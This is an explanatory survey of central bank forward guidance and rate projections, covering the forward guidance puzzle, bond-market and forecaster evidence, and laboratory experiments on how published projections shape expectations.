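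The Reserve Bank of New Zealand began publishing a projected path for interest rates in 1997. Norway's central bank followed in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. These banks revise their paths as the economy changes. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve began publishing a chart of dots, each showing where one policymaker thinks the policy rate should be at the end of a given year if the economy develops as that person expects. A dot is neither a forecast of what the committee will decide nor a promise by the committee.

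*Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (Bell, Chavaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer central banks now describe future policy in words and more publish projections of their own policy rate, often for several scenarios. Against this trend, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit projections in 2026.

Lars Svensson and Michael Woodford made the main theoretical case for this practice, which they call forecast targeting. The central bank adjusts its planned interest rates until its forecast meets a stated criterion, then publishes the forecast with its reasoning. The Bank of England, for example, has often described its criterion as a projection of 2 percent inflation eight quarters ahead.

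In the inflation example from the first section, inflation was 1 plus half of the published forecast, so the correct forecast was 2 percent. Suppose that higher energy costs raise the 1 to 1.5 while the policy rate is 3 percent. The correct forecast is now 3 percent. If each extra point on the policy rate lowers inflation by half a point, the bank can raise its rate to 4 percent and a forecast of 2 percent will come true again, because 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster took the economy as given and looked for a forecast that would come true, whereas a central bank can change its policy to make the forecast it wants come true. If the bank raised the rate without explanation and people still expected 3 percent, inflation would be 2.5 percent.

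*The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) presents forecast targeting as a way out of an old dispute between supporters of fixed rules and of free judgement. A central bank that follows a fixed rule, such as a constant growth rate for the money supply, is easy to check but responds badly to new circumstances. With forecast targeting, the bank can use everything it knows, including hunches that no equation captures. The public can still check its decisions against the criterion and learn from each report how the bank responds to news.

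A criterion that covers only inflation in two years' time doesn't determine the path of interest rates. The bank could raise its rate now, or wait and raise it by more next year. Woodford acknowledges this in a companion paper, *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (2007), and argues for a criterion that determines a single path and also takes account of the real economy. Another weakness of a fixed inflation target is that it requires the bank to raise its rate as soon as the economy recovers from a slump, whereas Eggertsson and Woodford's policy depends on the bank waiting longer.

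Forecast targeting therefore combines a promise to apply the bank's criterion with a forecast of the interest rates that will result. The promise can be Odyssean if the criterion makes the bank compensate for past misses, as a price-level target does. In *Current Issues in Forward Guidance* for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) similarly distinguishes explicit commitments about the path of policy from communication about forecasts and how the bank responds to events. Caballero and Simsek note, however, that people may take an interest rate projection as a commitment because the central bank controls the rate.

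### A promise that works too well

In the basic model, promises that people believe have implausibly large effects. McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson (2015), in *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited*, consider a central bank that promises to lower the real interest rate by one percentage point (measured as a quarterly rate, not an annual one) for a single quarter five years from now, and to change nothing else. If σ is 1, output rises by 1 percent immediately, just as it would if the bank made the same cut today. This happens because the formula for today's output gap gives a difference between the real rate and the natural rate the same weight whether it occurs now or 20 quarters ahead.

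This happens because households in the model like to spread their spending evenly. The promised cut makes spending before the cut ends cheaper than spending afterward, but it does not make spending this year cheaper than spending next year. Households therefore raise their spending by the same 1 percent in every quarter until the cut ends.

Inflation responds even more, rising about 18 times as much as after an immediate cut, because firms that set prices today expect five years of strong demand instead of one quarter. If β is 0.99, the ratio approaches 100 as the promised cut moves further into the future. The effects are larger still if the policy rate is stuck at zero, because higher expected inflation then lowers the real rate and raises spending again.

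Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Christina Patterson named this the forward guidance puzzle. They argued that the thought experiment assumes a larger change in long-term interest rates than a central bank can bring about. That is a reasonable objection to promises about a single quarter five years away, which no central bank makes. But Eggertsson and Woodford's result comes from the same two equations, so it may also overstate what a promise can do in a slump.

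### What the repairs change

McKay and colleagues keep rational expectations but assume that people cannot insure against a fall in their own income and can borrow only up to a limit. Someone who may reach that limit within five years has little reason to respond now to a rate cut that comes later. Spending more now would also run down the savings that protect them against a loss of income. In this model, a promise about rates five years ahead has about 40 percent of the effect it has in the basic model, and a promise about rates ten years ahead has almost no effect on output today.

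McKay and colleagues also consider a slump that lowers output by 4 percent. Keeping the policy rate at zero for a little over three extra quarters prevents the slump entirely in the basic model, but leaves a significant recession in theirs. The difference depends on who gains from a boom. Iván Werning found that guidance can be as powerful as in the basic model if everyone's income, assets and borrowing limits rise in proportion to the whole economy. In McKay and colleagues' model, the extra income goes disproportionately to people with high incomes.

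*A Behavioral New Keynesian Model* (Gabaix, 2020) changes how people form expectations. People in this model understand normal conditions but pay less attention to unusual events the further ahead they are. In Gabaix's main example, each quarter of delay multiplies the effect of an interest rate cut on today's output by 0.85. A cut a year ahead has about half the effect of one today, and a cut five years ahead has about 4 percent of it. Firms also look ahead less, so a cut promised for five years' time raises inflation less than half as much as an immediate cut, whereas in the standard model it raises inflation 18 times as much.

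The same formula implies that a cut promised for next year still raises inflation more than twice as much as an immediate one. Gabaix therefore solves the puzzle for distant promises but only reduces it for nearby ones. The 0.85 figure is also uncertain. Gabaix chose it to be more cautious than an earlier estimate of 0.65, and notes that economy-wide data make it hard to separate this kind of inattention from other influences.

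In *Forward Guidance without Common Knowledge* (2018), Angeletos and Lian assume that people are rational but unsure how others will respond. A shopkeeper may believe that rates will be low in five years and still wonder how much customers will spend before then. That depends on whether the customers have heard the announcement and what they expect other people to do. This chain of expectations has more steps when the promised cut is further away. If each step preserves three-quarters of the effect, ten steps preserve about 6 percent.

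Angeletos and Lian calculate that if everyone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that any other person has missed or ignored the news, guidance about rates five years ahead loses about 90 percent of its power. This is the loss for a given change in expected interest rates, so bond yields can respond fully to a promise that hardly changes the inflation and income people expect.

Most of that loss must come through expected inflation. In McKay and colleagues' experiment, where the real rate follows a fixed path, a single household would raise its spending by 0.91 percent even if nobody else responded. Doubts about whether others will respond could therefore remove only about a tenth of the 1 percent rise in output. These doubts matter far more when the policy rate is stuck at zero and inflation and spending drive each other up.

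Angeletos and Lian object to models like Gabaix's because people in them keep making the same mistake and never learn from it. This objection is strong for ordinary changes in interest rates, which happen often, but weaker for a promise made in a deep slump, which most people have rarely seen. In *A Behavioral Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian Model*, Pfäuti and Seyrich (2022) later combined the explanations based on unequal households and limited foresight in one model and found that the puzzle disappears.

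All three repairs reduce the effect of distant promises most. This is a problem for Eggertsson and Woodford's policy, because the longer people expect a slump to last, the further away the promised boom is.

### Projections as acts

Anthropologists and sociologists have studied central bank statements as acts that help create the economy they describe. Douglas Holmes, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at central banks, called the management of expectations a "performative art", and Benjamin Braun studied how the ECB practised it. Walter (2023) argues in *One future to bind them all?* that such work has too readily accepted that central banks are good at managing expectations.

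Walter uses a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking has given a warning as soon as the patient understands it. Austin called giving the warning an illocutionary act. Getting the patient to stop is a perlocutionary effect, which takes more than the patient's understanding. In the same way, a central bank can get bond traders to understand and accept its view of the future without getting firms and households to bring that future about. Walter argues that central banks focused on the traders and assumed that the wider economy would follow.

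The distinction between Delphic and Odyssean guidance is about whether the bank is making a forecast or a promise. Walter's distinction adds that spending may not change even when traders understand a promise correctly and believe it. The economists' revised models describe some reasons for this. In McKay and colleagues' model, households may be unable to borrow, and in Angeletos and Lian's, they may doubt that anyone else will respond. The models also estimate how much such obstacles matter, which Walter does not attempt.

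Walter offers the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the inflation that began in 2021 as signs of these limits. This evidence is weak because Walter relies on a stylised history of the Federal Reserve and does not test the argument against other explanations. Higher energy prices and disrupted supply chains, for instance, would have raised inflation after 2021 however well central banks had managed expectations.

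Austin's approach also draws attention to the conventions an audience uses to decide whether it has heard a forecast or a promise. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said it did not expect the conditions for a rate rise to be met until 2024 at the earliest. This was a forecast with a condition attached, but many Australians took it as a promise and borrowed accordingly. The bank raised its rate in May 2022, and that November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had acted on its guidance.

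## Do markets, forecasters and households believe central banks?

The Australians who borrowed because of their central bank's 2021 guidance had heard it and believed it, but people may miss such guidance or doubt it. An announcement can affect spending only if it first changes what somebody expects. That person may be a bond trader who reads the statement within seconds, a professional economic forecaster, or the owner of a small firm who does not know the inflation target.

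### Half an hour around an announcement

Traders are the easiest to study because bond prices change as soon as their expectations do. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, measured how American bond and share prices had responded to the Federal Reserve's announcements since 1990. The effect of announcements is hard to isolate because central banks and traders react to the same events.

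The change in interest-rate expectations over a whole day can be a misleading measure of how much a Fed decision surprised markets, as an example from Gürkaynak and colleagues shows. On 4 September 1992, the US government published a very weak employment report at 8:30 in the morning, and traders began to bet on lower interest rates. Later that morning the Fed cut its policy rate from 3.25 to 3 percent. The market's expectation of the policy rate fell by 0.22 percentage points over the whole day, but it did not change in the half-hour around the Fed's move, because traders had already worked out from the report what the Fed would do.

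Economists therefore compare prices before and after an announcement, typically from ten minutes before it to twenty minutes after, a method called high-frequency identification. Prices at the start of the window already reflect everything traders know, including what they expect the bank to do. If nothing else important happens in that half-hour, any change in prices comes from what was new in the announcement. The most useful prices are those of futures contracts that pay out according to the average policy rate in a later month.

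The surprise can go in the opposite direction to the decision. In June 2003 the Fed cut its rate by a quarter of a point, but many traders had expected half a point, so on this measure the cut was a surprise tightening of 0.13 points.

The method captures only surprises, so it shows no effect from an announcement that everyone expected, even if the announcement had changed expectations beforehand. In November 2010 the Fed said it would buy another $600 billion of government bonds, and yields hardly moved, probably because traders had expected it. The method could also mislead because bond yields include compensation for risk, which an announcement might change without affecting expected policy. Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, checked this possibility in three ways and found no sign that it mattered much.

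The surprises are also small. Nakamura and Steinsson put their typical size, measured by the standard deviation, at about 0.05 percentage points. They could not directly estimate how such small surprises affect output over the following year, because so many other things affect it too. And a change in yields shows that traders changed their minds about interest rates, but not why.

### How far guidance moves bond yields

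On 28 January 2004 the Fed left its policy rate unchanged, as traders had expected. But it dropped a phrase about keeping rates low for a "considerable period" and said instead that it could be patient about raising them. Within half an hour the two-year yield rose by 0.21 percentage points and the five-year yield by 0.25. These were the largest moves around any announcement in the 14 years that Gürkaynak and colleagues studied.

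They split each announcement into a surprise about the current policy rate and a surprise about its later path, which came mostly from the wording of the Fed's statements. They compared surprises of each kind that raised the interest rate expected a year ahead by about half a percentage point. The current-rate surprise raised the ten-year yield by 0.12 percentage points, and the path surprise raised it by 0.27. Path surprises accounted for more than three-quarters of the movement in five- and ten-year yields that announcements could explain.

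Statements still cannot replace decisions. Gürkaynak and colleagues stress that statements probably work by changing what traders expect the Fed to do, so a rate change has its effect earlier. Traders also needed longer to interpret new wording than a new interest rate.

*Measuring the effects of Federal Reserve forward guidance and asset purchases* (Swanson, 2021) extended the analysis to 241 announcements between 1991 and 2019 and separated the effects of guidance from those of the Fed's bond purchases. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation surprise moved yields, in hundredths of a percentage point.

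| Surprise | Two-year yield | Five-year yield | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher policy rate | +3.9 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Guidance towards higher rates | +4.6 | +5.0 | +3.9 |
| More bond purchases | −0.1 | −3.4 | −5.4 |

The August 2011 statement that rates would probably stay near zero until at least mid-2013 was a surprise about one and a half times as large as is typical for guidance. That implies a fall of roughly 0.07 percentage points in the two-year yield. If guidance raised the rate expected a year ahead by 0.25 points, a very large change by past standards, the two-year yield would rise by about 0.20 points and the ten-year yield by about 0.17.

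Swanson found that guidance had similar effects before, during and after the years when the policy rate was near zero. The effects persisted over the following months, so they were not just a brief overreaction by traders. The evidence that guidance changes what traders expect about interest rates is therefore strong, at least for the United States. But Swanson's estimates don't separate the reasons traders changed their minds, which may include learning something about the economy.

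### Did forecasters learn about the economy from the Fed?

Christina and David Romer argued in 2000 that the Fed knew more than private forecasters about future inflation, and that people could infer some of this knowledge from its interest rate decisions. Similarly, Nakamura and Steinsson found that when the Fed raised rates by more than expected, professional forecasters raised their forecasts of output growth. Standard models predict the opposite, because higher rates reduce spending.

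Nakamura and Steinsson call their explanation for this the Fed information effect. If the Fed's chair says the economy is strong enough to withstand higher rates, listeners may become more optimistic about it. In their model, about two-thirds of the rise in real interest rates after a surprise reflects a higher natural rate, the rate that would keep output at its potential. So if real rates rise by 0.3 points, people believe the economy can bear 0.2 points of that, and policy has tightened by only 0.1 points.

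Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, reproduced the result. In Nakamura and Steinsson's sample, a surprise tightening of one percentage point went with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the growth forecast. But Bauer and Swanson argue that the Fed and the forecasters were both reacting to earlier economic news.

Their argument depends on timing. The survey of forecasters takes place in the first few days of each month, whereas the Fed's announcements came on the 17th on average. The government usually publishes its employment report in between. Suppose a weak report leads forecasters to lower their growth forecasts and traders to expect a quarter-point rate cut, and the Fed then cuts by half a point. The next survey will show lower growth forecasts after a surprise cut, even if nobody learned anything about the economy from the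 Fed.

For this to happen regularly, traders must keep underestimating how strongly the Fed responds to news. Like Campbell and colleagues, Bauer and Swanson divide the policy rate into the Fed's usual response to the economy and departures from it. A surprise can come from such a departure, from the Fed seeing the economy differently than traders do, or from traders misjudging the usual response. Nakamura and Steinsson had assumed that traders knew the usual response. But news that was public before the announcements predicted between 12 and 20 percent of the variation in the surprises. If traders had full information and rational expectations, that news would have predicted almost none of it. Traders who were still learning the Fed's usual response, however, could have made such errors while using everything they knew.

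If Bauer and Swanson are right, the puzzle should disappear when they allow for the earlier news. The next table shows how forecasts changed, in percentage points, for each point of surprise tightening between 1990 and 2019.

| Forecast | Ignoring earlier news | Allowing for earlier news |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.39 | +0.33 |
| Output growth | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Inflation | +0.29 | −0.04 |

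After the correction, a surprise tightening goes with higher expected unemployment and lower expected growth, as standard models predict. Campbell and colleagues used the same kind of monthly comparison, so the correction also affects their evidence that forecasters took the Fed's guidance partly as news about the economy.

Nakamura and Steinsson had acknowledged that results from monthly surveys need stronger assumptions than results from a half-hour window. They also warned that researchers who try enough variables will find some that seem to predict surprises. That is a fair concern about any statistical correction, so the most useful evidence in the dispute may be a simple poll of the forecasters themselves. In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson asked all 52 forecasters in the survey how they responded to Fed announcements, and 36 replied. If the policy rate was unexpectedly high, 18 would lower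 their growth forecast, 13 would leave it unchanged, none would raise it, and 5 said it depended on other factors.

The Fed also publishes its policymakers' own forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. If forecasters thought the Fed knew more than they did, they should find these more informative than anything else it releases. But 24 of the 34 who answered this question did not revise their forecasts in response. One remarked that the Fed's forecasts tended to be "somewhat stale". People who sell forecasts may not like to admit borrowing from a competitor, though Bauer and Swanson promised them confidentiality. Their low opinion of the Fed's forecasts had some basis, because its internal forecasts were on average no more accurate than theirs.

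Share prices provide another test, because a surprise tightening normally lowers them but should lower them less if it also reveals good news about growth. Bauer and Swanson compared the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result with the other 110. For each point of surprise, shares fell by 8.0 percent after the ten and by 7.1 percent after the others. The difference means little with so few announcements, but it doesn't support the idea that those ten revealed good news.

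The older result about inflation has not held up well either. Jon Faust, Eric Swanson and Jonathan Wright found in 2004 that it depended on the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's Fed brought inflation down. When they left out those years, the Fed's inflation forecasts were no better than private ones.

Bauer and Swanson seem to have the better case about the Fed's regular announcements since 1990. They argue that the information effect, though not necessarily zero, is too small to see beside the ordinary effects of policy. Their evidence leaves out speeches and published minutes, where Anna Cieslak and Andreas Schrimpf (2019) found that information played a larger part. Even so, a central bank can probably teach professional forecasters more about its own behaviour than about the economy.

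### Do projections make forecasters agree?

If forecasters mainly need to know how the bank will behave, publishing the interest rates it expects should help them. Jain and Sutherland (2020), in *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, tested this with data on 23 economies from 1990 to mid-2017. They read more than 2,400 central bank reports and recorded which projections each bank published in each quarter. They then examined how much private forecasters disagreed and how far their average forecast was from the outcome, controlling for lasting differences between countries, worldwide events and volatile conditions.

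Publishing a projection of the policy rate did not reduce disagreement or error. Disagreement about short-term interest rates was about a fifth higher when banks published one, though this estimate is weakly significant. Jain and Sutherland suggest that such projections may be hard to interpret in uncertain times, may lose credibility after they prove wrong, or may be overlooked among the bank's other publications that day.

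Only five of the central banks in the sample published a rate projection, so the result depends on few cases. Before 2006, when most of the evidence came from New Zealand, these projections were associated with less disagreement and smaller errors. The later period includes the global financial crisis and the European debt crisis. Jain and Sutherland tried to account for these crises but could not rule out that they changed how people read the projections.

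Inflation projections helped more. Where banks published them, forecasters disagreed about 18 percent less on short-term interest rates three months ahead, and the error of their average forecast was about 24 percent smaller. The effect on inflation forecasts was weaker. This fits with Bauer and Swanson's finding that some forecasters used the Fed's economic forecasts as a clue to its next interest rate decision. Jain and Sutherland caution that they could not separate the effects of inflation and output projections, because banks usually publish them together.

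They also conclude that forward guidance tends to reduce disagreement and error in interest rate forecasts, with weaker effects on forecasts of inflation and output. The evidence for this is thin. Their main estimates distinguish guidance tied to a date, guidance tied to economic conditions, and vaguer guidance, and only three of the 24 estimates for interest rate forecasts are statistically significant at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce two or three, although all three here point towards less disagreement or smaller errors.

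Forecasters can also agree about where interest rates are heading but disagree about what that means for the economy. Philippe Andrade and colleagues (2019) found that when the Fed gave dates through which it expected to keep rates low, disagreement about short-term rates fell to a record low. But some forecasters became more optimistic about the economy and others more pessimistic. They seem to have disagreed about whether the guidance was Odyssean, a promise of cheap credit, or Delphic, a forecast of a weak economy.

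### A path that markets rejected

Low disagreement among forecasters does not show that they believe the central bank, since they may all think it is wrong. In September 2011 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, published a path on which its policy rate would rise by about 0.75 percentage points over the next six quarters. Svensson (2015), in *Forward Guidance*, reports that market prices implied a fall of about 0.75 points over the same period, both before and after the announcement. By the end of that period, the rate implied by market prices was therefore about 1.5 points below the Riksbank's path, even though the Riksbank sets the rate.

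The market was right. The policy rate was 2 percent when the Riksbank published its path and had fallen to 1 percent by the end of 2012. Svensson was then on the bank's executive board and had argued for a lower path, so he was not a neutral observer, but the figures are not in dispute.

Traders could believe the Riksbank was sincere and still reject its rate path if they expected a weaker economy than the bank did and thought it would change its mind when the weakness appeared. A projection without a commitment encourages this reasoning. While traders disbelieved the path, borrowing in Sweden was much cheaper than the Riksbank intended.

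Svensson finds great successes as well as great failures in Sweden's record of publishing interest rate paths, so one failure does not show that they never work. But this failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a central bank can make people expect a given interest rate simply because it controls that rate.

### How recent errors weaken a forecast

People may pay less attention to a central bank whose last forecast was badly wrong. McMahon and Rholes's *Building Central Bank Credibility* tested this in an experiment that paid participants according to their performance. Participants saw a central bank's inflation forecasts and its record, and the bank's accuracy affected how much they relied on it. They gave too much weight to how accurate it had been most recently, especially when it had done badly. A written explanation alongside the forecast restored some of the lost credibility.

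This complicates the search for a forecast that comes true. In the example from the first section, inflation was 1 percent plus half of the inflation people expected, and people would expect 3 percent without a published forecast. If they move halfway towards the bank's figure, the correct forecast is about 2.33 percent. Suppose the bank publishes its target of 2 percent instead. People expect 2.5 percent, inflation is 2.25 percent, and the forecast misses by 0.25 points. If people now move only a quarter of the way towards the bank's figure, the correct forecast rises to about 2.43 percent, and a second forecast of 2 percent would miss by 0.375 points.

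Each error in this example makes the next one larger, so a bank that always publishes its target can lose its influence even without a new shock. McMahon and Rholes likewise find that inflation can become more persistent in a model where credibility depends on recent forecasts. An experiment cannot show how quickly real firms and households would react, and many of them may not know the bank's forecast.

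### What households and firms hear

In August 2020 the Fed announced a major change of strategy, which was front-page news in the financial press. After periods of inflation below 2 percent, the Fed would aim for inflation somewhat above 2 percent for a time. This resembled the promise of extra inflation that Eggertsson and Woodford had recommended for a slump.

In *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues used a daily survey to test whether American households noticed the Federal Reserve's move to average inflation targeting. The share who reported hearing news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard news were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy correctly, and their expectations were no different. The researchers also explained the strategy to randomly chosen households,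 whose expectations changed no differently from those of households who read about an ordinary inflation target.

American managers seem to be little better informed. Candia, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2021) found in *The Inflation Expectations of U.S. Firms* that most knew little about recent inflation or monetary policy. The same was true in New Zealand, where the central bank had targeted inflation for about 25 years.

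People do respond when they are shown the information. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in a panel that records household purchases. They asked people what inflation they expected, then showed randomly chosen groups different information and asked again. Because the groups were random, differences between their revisions can be attributed to the information.

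On average, reading the Fed's full statement changed expectations about as much as reading a single sentence giving its inflation target. A newspaper article about the same meeting had about half the effect, perhaps because readers trusted it less. Follow-up surveys suggested that most of the effect had faded within about six months.

In a second experiment, reported in *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave more than 25,000 Americans different combinations of information about past, present and future inflation and interest rates. Information about rates this year and next strongly affected what people expected, but adding projections for later years had no further effect. Gabaix's model, in which people pay less attention to the distant future, implies something similar.

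Experiments with firms give similar results. Since 2012, the Bank of Italy has told a random group of firms in its quarterly survey the latest inflation rate before asking for their forecasts. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) found that these firms' forecasts moved strongly towards that rate.

Announcements probably achieve less than the experiments suggest. Some participants may simply repeat a number they have just seen, and all of them receive information that most people never look for. If reading a statement lowers a person's expected inflation by one point, but only one person in ten comes across it, the average falls by a tenth of a point. In Angeletos and Lian's model, guidance about the distant future loses most of its power even if people think only one person in four has missed it. The actual share of households that miss it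 is probably much higher.

Guidance can still make a family's mortgage cheaper even if the family never hears of it, but a central bank's promise of a boom after a slump works fully only if households expect the boom too.

Ignoring the central bank may be reasonable when inflation is low and steady. In *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025) compared survey experiments from different countries and years. They found that as inflation rose in rich countries after the pandemic, households and firms became better informed about it, so they responded less when researchers gave them information about inflation and monetary policy.

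## Do announcements move inflation, output and other outcomes?

People who change their expectations after an announcement may still spend, hire and set prices as before. We also cannot tell from a forecast's accuracy whether it had any effect. In the table, a central bank always publishes a forecast of 2 percent inflation.

| | Inflation without the forecast | Inflation with the forecast | Error | Effect |
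|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts, and the forecast is right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| People react, and the forecast comes true | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| People react, but too little | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Nobody reacts, and the forecast is wrong | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A central bank's forecast accuracy doesn't measure how much its forecasts affect inflation. Its forecasts can be accurate even if nobody listens to them, and a forecast that misses by 2 percentage points can lower inflation as much as one that is exactly right. To measure the effect, economists need to know what inflation would have been without the forecast, which they never observe. In a laboratory, they can run many copies of the same economy and publish forecasts in only some of them.

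### Economies that run on students' forecasts

Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2022), in *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections*, added announcements to the kind of learning-to-forecast experiment described earlier. They recruited 168 people in Berlin, nearly all students, and divided them into 24 economies of seven. Participants earned money for predicting the next period's inflation. A computer fed the median prediction into a version of the basic model of monetary policy, which produced actual inflation, output and the interest rate. Because the model already makes outcomes depend on beliefs, the experiment tests only whether published projections can change beliefs enough, and in the right direction, to steady an economy that works like the model.

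After eight rounds without projections, the best forecaster in each group took over the central bank's forecasting. In some economies this person published a projection every round, with the help of two figures from the computer. The first approximated a fixed point, meaning a projection that comes true once it is published. The computer found it by trying many possible projections, estimating the inflation each would produce, and picking the one closest to coming true. The second figure was the expectation that would bring inflation to its target at once. Ahrens and colleagues call a projection "strategic" if it lies between the two, because the bank is then adjusting its honest forecast to steer the economy.

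In other economies, an algorithm published strategic projections, the computer published random projections between −5 and 5 percent, or nobody published anything. During 20 rounds of normal conditions, strategic projections cut inflation's average squared distance from its target by about two-thirds and output's by about one-third. With them, inflation came close to its target within five rounds on average, and it took about three times as long without projections. Random projections made participants disagree more but had no significant effect on inflation or output, because people mostly ignored them.

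The computer then hit every economy with four negative demand shocks in a row, which pushed the interest rate to zero. In normal times the bank offsets part of any change in expected inflation, and with expected output held fixed, a one-point fall in expected inflation lowers actual inflation by about 0.95 points. When the rate is stuck at zero, the same fall lowers inflation by 1.29 points. This can cause a deflationary spiral, in which people expect prices to fall by 5 percent a year and prices fall by about 5.3 percent, then people expect 5.3 percent and prices fall by about 5.6 percent.

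| Published projections | Economies | Deflationary spirals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| A participant's | 6 | 1 |
| The algorithm's | 6 | 0 |
| Random, then the algorithm's once the shocks began | 6 | 1 |

With so few economies, the difference between three spirals in six and two in eighteen could be partly due to chance. Of the six participants who ran a central bank, only one participant's economy fell into a spiral, and that participant had published the honest projection, which predicted it. The other five published projections that were too optimistic, and their economies recovered. Ahrens and colleagues also simulated economies in which everyone adopts the bank's projection. In normal times, honest projections made inflation steadier than no projections did. After the shocks, they led to a spiral every time, while the algorithm's optimistic projections never did.

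Optimism made the projections less credible. Ahrens and colleagues measured credibility on a scale from 0 to 1 by how closely participants' forecasts followed the projection. The algorithm's credibility fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the recession began, and participants were less likely to adopt a projection if the previous one had missed by a lot. But in the economies that had seen random numbers, credibility recovered from about zero to 0.4 once the algorithm took over, even though recessions are hard to forecast.

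### Which projections steady an economy?

*Coordinating expectations through central bank projections* (Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen, 2020) compared different kinds of projection in 24 groups of seven students at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Participants had to forecast both inflation and output, and they knew the equations of the economy. Each group played two runs of 30 periods. The table shows how much output and inflation varied in the second run, where 1 is the variation rational expectations would produce.

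| Published projections | Output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| Interest rates | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Output and inflation, assuming rational expectations | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Output and inflation, assuming partly backward-looking expectations | 0.88 | 2.37 |

Projections of output and inflation that assumed rational expectations removed nearly all the excess variation, although the effect on inflation was only just significant and did not appear in the first run. Interest rate projections had no reliable effect. They worked when the shocks were mild, but in two of the three most volatile sequences participants went back to extrapolating from the past. To use an interest rate projection, participants had to work out what it implied for inflation and output, and few did. Only 13 percent of their inflation forecasts came within 0.05 points of the implied figure, compared with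 11 percent in groups that saw no projection and 38 percent when the bank published an inflation projection.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because previous experiments had found that people forecast partly by looking backwards. A bank that assumes this should predict the economy better. Participants did find the inflation projections based on this assumption believable, and used them for more than 40 percent of their inflation forecasts, though they used the output projections less than 30 percent of the time. But the projections were not fixed points, because if most people adopted one, actual inflation would move further from zero than projected. A participant who expected others to follow the projection therefore did best by forecasting inflation even further from zero. By contrast, the projections based on rational expectations would have been right on average if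 everyone had adopted them.

Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen found that the interest rate projections and the backward-looking inflation projections lost credibility after large errors, with participants becoming less likely to use them. They found no such effect for the projections based on rational expectations. The rational expectations projections also barely changed the accuracy of participants' own forecasts, so a researcher who looked only at forecast errors would have missed the gain in stability.

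Central banks often publish a range around their forecast to show how unsure they are. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, tested the effect of such a range in 36 experimental sessions. In half of the sessions, groups of seven shared an economy, and in the rest each participant had their own. Some participants saw a single projected path for inflation, some saw the same path with a band around it, and some saw neither. In the groups, participants used the path for 41 percent of their forecasts of the next period's inflation, and for 34 percent when it came with a band. The path alone made participants about 0.1 points less uncertain about their forecasts, but adding the band cancelled this reduction.

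Yet in the groups, neither kind of projection made inflation significantly more stable. As expected, inflation varied least with the path alone and most with no projection, but with only six groups of each kind, the differences could be due to chance. People who had an economy to themselves used the projections slightly less than people in groups did, at 38 percent for the path alone (three points lower) and 25 percent for the path with the band (nine points lower). Rholes and Petersen conclude that projections work mainly by helping people coordinate. The three-point gap seems too small to support that conclusion, though the nine-point gap fits it better.

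In another laboratory study, *Central Bank Communication that Works*, Kryvtsov and Petersen (2020) found that announcements about future policy moved individual forecasts less than simple statements about the past did. The simple statements had the most effect on the less accurate forecasters. Of these kinds of communication, interest rate projections are the hardest for readers to understand and therefore have the weakest support from experiments, although they are the closest to forward guidance.

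### Guidance in real economies

The half-hour surprises in bond markets are typically about 0.05 percentage points, too small for economists to detect their effect by comparing them directly with later output. Suppose that a one-point surprise lowers output by 1 percent a year later. A typical surprise would then lower it by 0.05 percent. If other causes typically move output by 2 percent over the year, economists would need about 6,400 announcements to distinguish the effect from zero, which would take 800 years at eight announcements a year.

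Economists therefore model how output, prices and interest rates usually move together, which accounts for much of the other variation but requires more assumptions. Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi did this in *Monetary Policy Surprises, Credit Costs, and Economic Activity* (2015), using surprises in both guidance and the current rate. After a surprise tightening, American industrial production fell for about a year and a half. Consumer prices fell only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. Valerie Ramey (2016) used the same surprises with a method that requires fewer assumptions and found no such fall in output.

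Brent Bundick and Lee Smith's *The Dynamic Effects of Forward Guidance Shocks* (2020) studied guidance given while the Federal Reserve's rate was near zero. Announcements that lowered the expected path of rates led to moderate increases in output and prices. In *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification*, Bauer and Swanson added speeches by the Fed's chair and removed the part of each surprise that earlier news could predict. These changes made their estimates of policy's effect on the economy much larger. So guidance probably moves output in the intended direction, but the estimated size depends heavily on method, and the evidence about inflation is weaker.

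One reason the average effects are weak may be that people react differently to the same announcement. Andrade and colleagues found that American forecasters were split over whether guidance was good or bad news about the economy, and Jain and Sutherland suggest that such splits are probably more general. If firms are split in the same way, some will invest more and others less.

### When people expect more inflation, do they spend more?

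In the basic model, people who expect higher inflation spend more now, because their real interest rate has fallen. Survey experiments like those in the previous section can test this if researchers also track how much participants spend afterwards.

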